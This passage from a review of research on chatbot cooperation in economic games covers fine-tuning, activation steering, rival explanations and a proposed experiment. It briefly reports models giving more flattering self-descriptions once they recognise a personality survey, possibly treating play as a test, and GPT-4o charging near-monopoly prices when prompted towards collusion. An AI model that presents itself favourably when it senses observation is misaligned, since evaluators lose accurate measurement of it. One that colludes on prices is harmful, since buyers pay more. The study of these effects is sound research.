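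The selfish copy never returned its partner's cooperation, whereas the original almost always did. The moral copy became more sensitive to payoffs. It returned cooperation 100 per cent of the time in five versions of the game, but only 32 per cent of the time in the version where doing so meant giving up 45 points.

The training did not always have the intended effect. The selfish copy still cooperated every time it played first, even though it would have earned more by defecting if others had played as it predicted. Lu and colleagues suspect that too many of their training examples were cases in which cooperating first was the best selfish move.

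Describing GPT-4o as selfish or moral in the prompt worked less well, since it cooperated at high rates under both descriptions. OpenAI's small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, hardly cooperated even without the extra training, much as Li and Shirado found with o1.

The experiment gives the third premise some support, because its effects spread beyond the prisoner's dilemma. The selfish copy returned money much less often in the trust game, which was not in its training examples. The extra training also made GPT-4o better at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers. So training on choices in a game can change how a chatbot behaves in conversation, but the usual explanation requires training on conversation to change choices in games. Lu and colleagues trained the model on worked examples of choices, without ratings or polite replies. They showed that GPT-4o's cooperation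 is easy to change, but this is not evidence about where it came from.

A cooperative player isn't necessarily good for everyone else. Lu and colleagues also had the models set prices in a market with two sellers. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o charged the highest prices, close to those of a monopoly, and the moral copy charged the lowest.

### Changing generosity from inside the model

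Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity while it plays, a method called activation steering. Sun and Zhang had Qwen 2.5-7B respond to 50 moral dilemmas, sometimes telling it to be altruistic and sometimes telling it to be selfish. They averaged the difference in internal activity between the two sets of responses. Adding a multiple of that difference during a game should make the model more altruistic, and subtracting it should make the model less so.

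Pushing towards altruism raised the model's average gift in the dictator game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100, and made the model cooperate more often in the prisoner's dilemma. Pushing the other way had a weaker effect. Strong pushes that way even increased offers in the dictator and ultimatum games, so the opposite of this "altruism" may not be selfishness.

Sometimes the model's words changed more than its choices. In one game, the model had caused another player to lose $100 and could decide how much to pay back. The strongest push towards altruism tripled the altruism rating that another language model gave its answers, but raised the payment by only 50%.

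Sun and Zhang found a sharper split between words and actions when they steered the same model towards forgiveness. In trust games where the partner had betrayed it earlier, the model talked more about rebuilding confidence but became more cautious with its money, sending only about $30. This is direct evidence that a change in how a model talks may not bring a matching change in what it does.

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to separate the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. In the dictator game, the model gave away 46.4 per cent of its money by default, 49.1 per cent when told to be generous and 22.1 per cent when told to be selfish. The researchers picked out the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous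 and selfish instructions.

They then kept the generous prompt but set some of these features to the values they had under the selfish prompt. Changing the features that are more active in tasks requiring step-by-step reasoning reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, well over a third of the difference between the two prompts. Changing the features associated with quicker judgements reduced it by 1.0 point, and changing randomly chosen features from the rest of the 2,048 reduced it by 0.6 points.

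Zhang and colleagues also sorted the features by the words they promote. Features that promote strategy-related words, such as "split" and "minimal", substantially affected giving, while those that promote emotional words, such as "sad" and "fun", had little effect. Emotional language isn't the same as politeness, but this is another sign that a model's tone and its generosity can depend on different internal processes.

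The same intervention also changed the model's choices in other games. As an investor in the trust game, the model normally sent 16.4 per cent of its money. A push towards generosity raised this to 43.2 per cent, and a push towards selfishness lowered it to 2.8 per cent. The intervention barely changed the model's answers to three numerical puzzles, so it wasn't just making every number larger.

These results show that a model can have something like a general setting for generosity, as the third premise requires. But neither study compared a model before and after tuning, so we can't tell whether feedback training produced that setting.

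### Separate verdicts for tone and choices

There is fairly strong evidence that tuning changes a model's tone. InstructGPT produced fewer toxic replies than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, and tuned models' social media replies were generally easier to distinguish from people's than base models' replies were. But both comparisons test whole training procedures, so they can't show how much of the change came from raters preferring courteous replies.

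The evidence that training for polite answers causes cooperative choices in games is weak, and the most direct comparison is mostly evidence against it. In comparisons of models before and after a stage of tuning, only the increase in one-off public goods contributions and the higher claims in the traveller's dilemma support this explanation. Differences between developers' models don't settle the question, because developers use different training texts and example answers as well as different ratings.

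Feedback training may still have made GPT-4 more cooperative, since it is a different model with its own training recipe.

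## Other explanations for the difference

The fourth premise is that nothing else explains the difference between chatbots and people as well as feedback training does. At least six other explanations are possible. Four concern the chatbot: the text it learned from, its assistant role, the lack of real money, and a tendency to look good when observed. The other two concern the comparison with people.

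Several of these conditions apply to every chatbot. They might make chatbots more generous than people on average, but they can't explain why some models cooperate more than others. Affonso gave 25 models the same prompts and no real money, and their cooperation rates still ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent.

### Training text about the games

The prisoner's dilemma probably appears many times in a language model's training data. If the model's choices come from that text, it should recognise the game and keep giving the familiar answer even when new payoffs make that answer a poor one.

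Models do recognise such games. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) showed 14 models the rules of a game in which two players score points by choosing the same option. They asked each model ten times whether the rules reminded it of any theory. Most models identified a coordination game and gave the best move after a success. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the options would hide a game's structure. They think ruling out memory would require an entirely new game or strict control over the model's training data. But a model that can name a game when asked doesn't necessarily use that knowledge when it plays.

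Changing the payoffs is a more direct test. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) did this with twelve open models. In one version of the ultimatum game, a responder who refused an offer received 40 points instead of nothing, so refusing any lower offer earned more. Only one model, also the only one trained to reason, set its cutoff correctly. Qwen3-32B refused offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37, even though refusing would have earned more. People often refuse offers below a third of the total, which is close to Qwen3-32B's cutoff, so the model may have memorized it. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points, which looks more like ignoring the payoffs than memorization.

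These results show that some models don't work out their choices from the payoffs, but not that models learned to cooperate from text. Models could also have learned to defect from text, since it includes textbooks that explain why a selfish player defects as well as newspaper columns that may praise people who share. Bin Tareaf found that three of ten models defected in a final round even though they had nothing to gain from it, so they may have picked up the well-known habit of defecting at the end.

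Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that models cooperated more when given a moralised description of a prisoner's dilemma than a neutral one with the same payoffs. But most of the small models that Gao and Raffo tested cooperated more than people did, even though the prompt never named the game and called the options blue and yellow. The prompt did show the payoffs, so a model could still have recognised the game.

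Training text and feedback training can together make a chatbot more cooperative. In theory, feedback training multiplies the probability a model already gives each answer. If the training text describes equal splits as fair, the model may already tend to propose them, and even a slight preference among raters for fair-sounding answers could make an equal split almost certain. Training text would replace feedback training as an explanation only if the model were just as cooperative before feedback training.

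### The instruction to be a helpful assistant

In the 2024 study, Mei and colleagues told the chatbots before each game that they were helpful assistants. If this instruction made the chatbots generous, a different role should make them less generous. The researchers tried seven occupations, including mathematician, journalist and investment fund manager, each with a list of the job's tasks.

In the dictator game, GPT-3.5 gave away less when it played a mathematician than when it played an assistant. It gave away more as a journalist, a public relations specialist or a fund manager, so the assistant role was not especially generous. GPT-4 still gave $50 in these roles, so the instruction to be helpful doesn't explain GPT-4's most clearly altruistic choice.

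GPT-4 was easier to influence as the responder in the ultimatum game. It demanded less as a mathematician and more as a legislator, although only the decrease was statistically significant. Mei and colleagues describe no occupation effects for the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, the games that measure cooperation. But GPT-4o cooperated in Li and Shirado's games without an assistant instruction.

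Other models react strongly to the persona they are given. When Bin Tareaf gave Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B a self-interested persona, both went from cooperating in every round to never cooperating. Such results may depend on the prompt's layout as well as its meaning. Ye and colleagues told models to be strategic and maximise their own payoff, and wrote this persona in three formats. The table shows the largest gap in cooperation between formats for each model.

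| Model | Gap between formats (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | about 1 |

When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated far more often if the prompt was written as a paragraph of prose than as a bulleted list. An experimenter who compares one assistant prompt with one mathematician prompt may therefore be measuring the effect of layout.

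The assistant role is hard to separate from training. Deleting the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" doesn't undo the training that made the model an assistant, and that training is probably why the sentence has an effect. The experiments with occupations test only whether the sentence is necessary for the difference.

### Playing for imaginary money

GPT-4 lost nothing when it gave away $50. If this explains its generosity, people should also be more generous with imaginary money than with real money.

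In a 1994 experiment, the economist Robert Forsythe and others had some people divide real money and others imaginary money. Dictators gave less when the money was real. Offers in the ultimatum game were much the same either way, which makes sense because even a selfish proposer has to offer enough to avoid a refusal.

Mei and colleagues state in their 2024 study that the chatbots' payoffs were fictitious, but not whether the students were paid. If the students also played for imaginary money, as people often do in class, the lack of pay can't explain why they gave about half as much as GPT-4. In the study by Gao and Raffo, the people in their human data earned money for their points and the models didn't, so some of the gap could come from pay.

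Researchers can't pay a chatbot in a way that is known to matter to it, so they can only change the sum mentioned in the prompt. When Lu and colleagues did this, GPT-4o's choices didn't change, but that may be because the stakes were imaginary or because it was following a fixed rule.

Playing without pay removes a reason to be selfish, but that alone doesn't make a model generous. GPT-5 Nano also had nothing to lose, and it almost never cooperated. The lack of pay is therefore best understood as a condition that lets other influences, including feedback training, affect a model's choices without the model losing anything.

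### Looking good to an observer

People often behave better when someone is watching, and a chatbot may have learned to do the same. If so, it should choose more generously when the prompt mentions an observer or asks it to explain its choices. Mei and colleagues tested both kinds of prompt in the dictator game.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5's average gift | GPT-4's average gift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $35.20 | $50 |
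| Mentions a game host | $41.70 | $50 |
| Asks for an explanation | $46.20 | $50 |

GPT-3.5's results fit the prediction. The evidence about the observer is weak, however, because the prompt only described the game host handing the player $100. GPT-3.5 may have given more because the money was a gift rather than because the host was there. The difference was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and it was one of many such changes tested in the study. Asking for an explanation had a larger and more reliable effect (p = 0.002). It made GPT-3.5 more generous, whereas reasoning step by step made GPT-4o less cooperative in Li and Shirado's study. Having to justify a choice to someone may encourage generosity more than working out a choice does.

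GPT-4 did not react to the host or to the request for an explanation. It may be generous whether or not anyone is watching, or it may have treated every session as a test, since the standard prompt opened with "Hi, let's play a game".

Personality questionnaires provide better evidence of this kind of behaviour. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave eight models a 100-statement questionnaire and varied how many statements appeared in each prompt. When prompts contained more statements, the models described themselves as more outgoing, more agreeable and less anxious. GPT-4's agreeableness rose from 3.64 out of 5 with one statement per prompt to 4.41 with twenty, an increase equal to 1.20 standard deviations of human scores.

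The models seem to have identified the statements as part of a personality survey. After seeing only five, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could do so more than 90 per cent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as showing it five statements at once. Paraphrasing the statements or changing their order made little difference. Rewording every statement to mean its opposite reduced the shift by about half, so part of it may have come from a tendency to agree with whatever the prompt contained.

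This could help explain why GPT-4 scored low on agreeableness in the 2024 study but played generously. Mei and colleagues presented each statement in a separate session, the format in which Salecha and colleagues found the least flattering answers. If GPT-4's score had risen by 1.20 standard deviations, it would have outscored about 77 per cent of people instead of 32, assuming human scores follow a bell curve. This is only a rough illustration, since the two studies used different questionnaires and versions of GPT-4.

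*PNAS Nexus* published a version of the study later in 2024. *The Personality Trap* (2026) interprets results like these as a sign that questionnaires may partly measure how a model presents itself, not only stable traits. It also notes that researchers still disagree about whether questionnaires can measure a model's personality at all.

Models that describe themselves more flatteringly don't always cooperate more. Llama 3's answers shifted by 0.98 standard deviations and Llama 2's by only 0.18, but Llama 2 was more cooperative in the games run by Fontana and colleagues. If a tendency to present themselves favorably were the main cause of the models' cooperation, Llama 3 should have been more cooperative.

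Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, is the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from feedback training. A model that earns higher scores for answers that raters approve of could learn to present itself well, and might then choose an equal split because it sounds fair. Salecha and colleagues leave open whether training on preferences causes the bias.

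### Which people the chatbots are compared with

GPT-4 may look generous because the people in the 2024 study were unusually selfish. Most were college and high-school students, and more than half of the recorded game sessions took place in the United States. The participants were also playing on a platform for economics classes. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students came closer than other people to the outcomes theory predicts. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, theory predicts mutual defection.

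The table compares the students with averages that Affonso and Bin Tareaf cite from other research. The figures for the 2024 study come from its reported payoffs and cooperation rates. All figures are percentages.

| Choice | Students in the 2024 study | Other human averages | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | 45 | 37 | 92 |
| Dictator game: share given away | 26 | 28 | 50 |
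| Trust game: share returned by the banker | 39 | 37 | 59 |
| Trust game: share invested | 44 | 50 | 46 |
| Public goods game: share contributed | 45 | 38 overall, about 50 in first rounds | 52 |

The students were not unusually selfish by this standard. In the first three rows, GPT-4 is well above both groups of people, so only a far more generous comparison group would remove the gap. In the last two rows, GPT-4 invested slightly more than the students but less than people in other studies, and it contributed about as much to the common pot as people usually do at the start. The evidence that GPT-4 is more trusting or more willing to contribute than people is therefore fragile.

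People also vary a lot around these averages. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games found that older adults give more than students. The 2024 study pools players from 59 countries, so its single human figure doesn't show differences between cultures. People's cooperation changed with the payoffs in the experiment by Lu and colleagues, and with the choice of partner in the human data that Gao and Raffo used. But even the highest rate in either dataset, 56.1 per cent with a fixed partner, is far below GPT-4's 92 per cent.

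If the comparison group was poorly chosen, the difference to explain would be smaller, but that would not explain why a chatbot behaves as it does or why versions of the same model behave differently.

### Many answers from one model

For each game, Mei and colleagues compared repeated answers from one chatbot with single answers from thousands of people. This could explain why GPT-4's choices varied so little, but repetition alone doesn't raise or lower an average.

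Thirty sessions with GPT-4 give a good estimate of how GPT-4 plays, but GPT-4 is only one chatbot, so the average is weaker evidence about chatbots in general. About 45 per cent of the students cooperated in the first round. Two students drawn at random would both cooperate about one time in five, and an experimenter who tested only those two might conclude that students are cooperative. Similarly, the 2024 study drew its main results from only two models, both made by OpenAI.

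Testing more models helps less when many of them come from the same family. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Bin Tareaf found that ten of twelve models cooperated more often than the 20 to 50 per cent that is usual for people. Of the other two, one cooperated 7 per cent of the time and the other never did. But seven of the twelve belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and models from one family share much of their training, so they are not twelve independent examples.

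### An experiment to separate the explanations

To find out what feedback training contributes, researchers have to change the feedback and keep everything else the same. They can't do this by comparing finished products, but they can with the open models that developers release at each stage of training.

1. **Models.** Start with Olmo 3 after its training on example answers. Train three copies on the same pairs of everyday replies, matched for length and accuracy, with no games or questions about fairness among them. The first copy learns to prefer the more courteous reply in each pair and the second the curter one. For the third, a coin toss decides. Test the base model as well, and repeat the experiment with a second family, such as Llama 3.1.
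2. **Game.** Two players have 10 points each and choose once, at the same moment, whether to pay a fixed price so that the other player receives 6 points. At a price of 1, 3 or 5 points, this is a prisoner's dilemma.
3. **Checks on the payoffs.** Add a version in which the price is 8 points, so that paying it lowers the joint total, and one in which the giver earns a point by giving.
4. **Prompts.** Describe the game either in the usual way or through an unfamiliar story with the same payoffs. Assign the role of a helpful assistant, the role of a mathematician or no role. Tell the model that a researcher will judge its choice, that nobody will read it, or nothing about an audience.
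5. **People.** Have people of different ages play the same game, half of them for real money and half for imaginary money.

Each prompt would need several layouts, with the options in both orders. In Bin Tareaf's tests, reversing the order in which the two actions were listed reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Feedback training | The courteous copy cooperates more than the coin-toss copy, and the curt copy less, under every prompt |
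| Training text | All the copies and the base model cooperate in the usual version, but much less in the unfamiliar story |
| Assistant role | Cooperation is high in the assistant role and falls in the other roles, whichever replies a copy learned to prefer |
| Imaginary money | People who play for imaginary money cooperate about as much as the models, and people who play for real money cooperate less |
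| Looking good | Cooperation rises when a researcher will judge the choice and falls when nobody will read it |

The researchers would also measure how polite each copy is in ordinary conversation. If the courteous and curt copies differed clearly in tone but cooperated equally often, that would be strong evidence against the usual explanation, at least for these models.

More than one prediction could come true. If the courteous copy cooperated more than the others only when a researcher would judge its choice, the feedback would have taught it to look good. If it cooperated more only in the usual version of the game, the feedback would have strengthened something the model had learned from text.

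The version in which giving takes 8 points from the giver would show whether a model is trying to increase the joint payoff. If it is, it would stop giving, because the giver would lose more points than the recipient gains. A model that has merely learned that giving sounds kind might continue. In the version where giving earns the giver a point, both selfish and generous players should give. A copy that gives no more often in that version than when it loses 5 points by giving probably isn't responding to the payoffs, and its choices in the other versions would be weak evidence about its willingness to cooperate.
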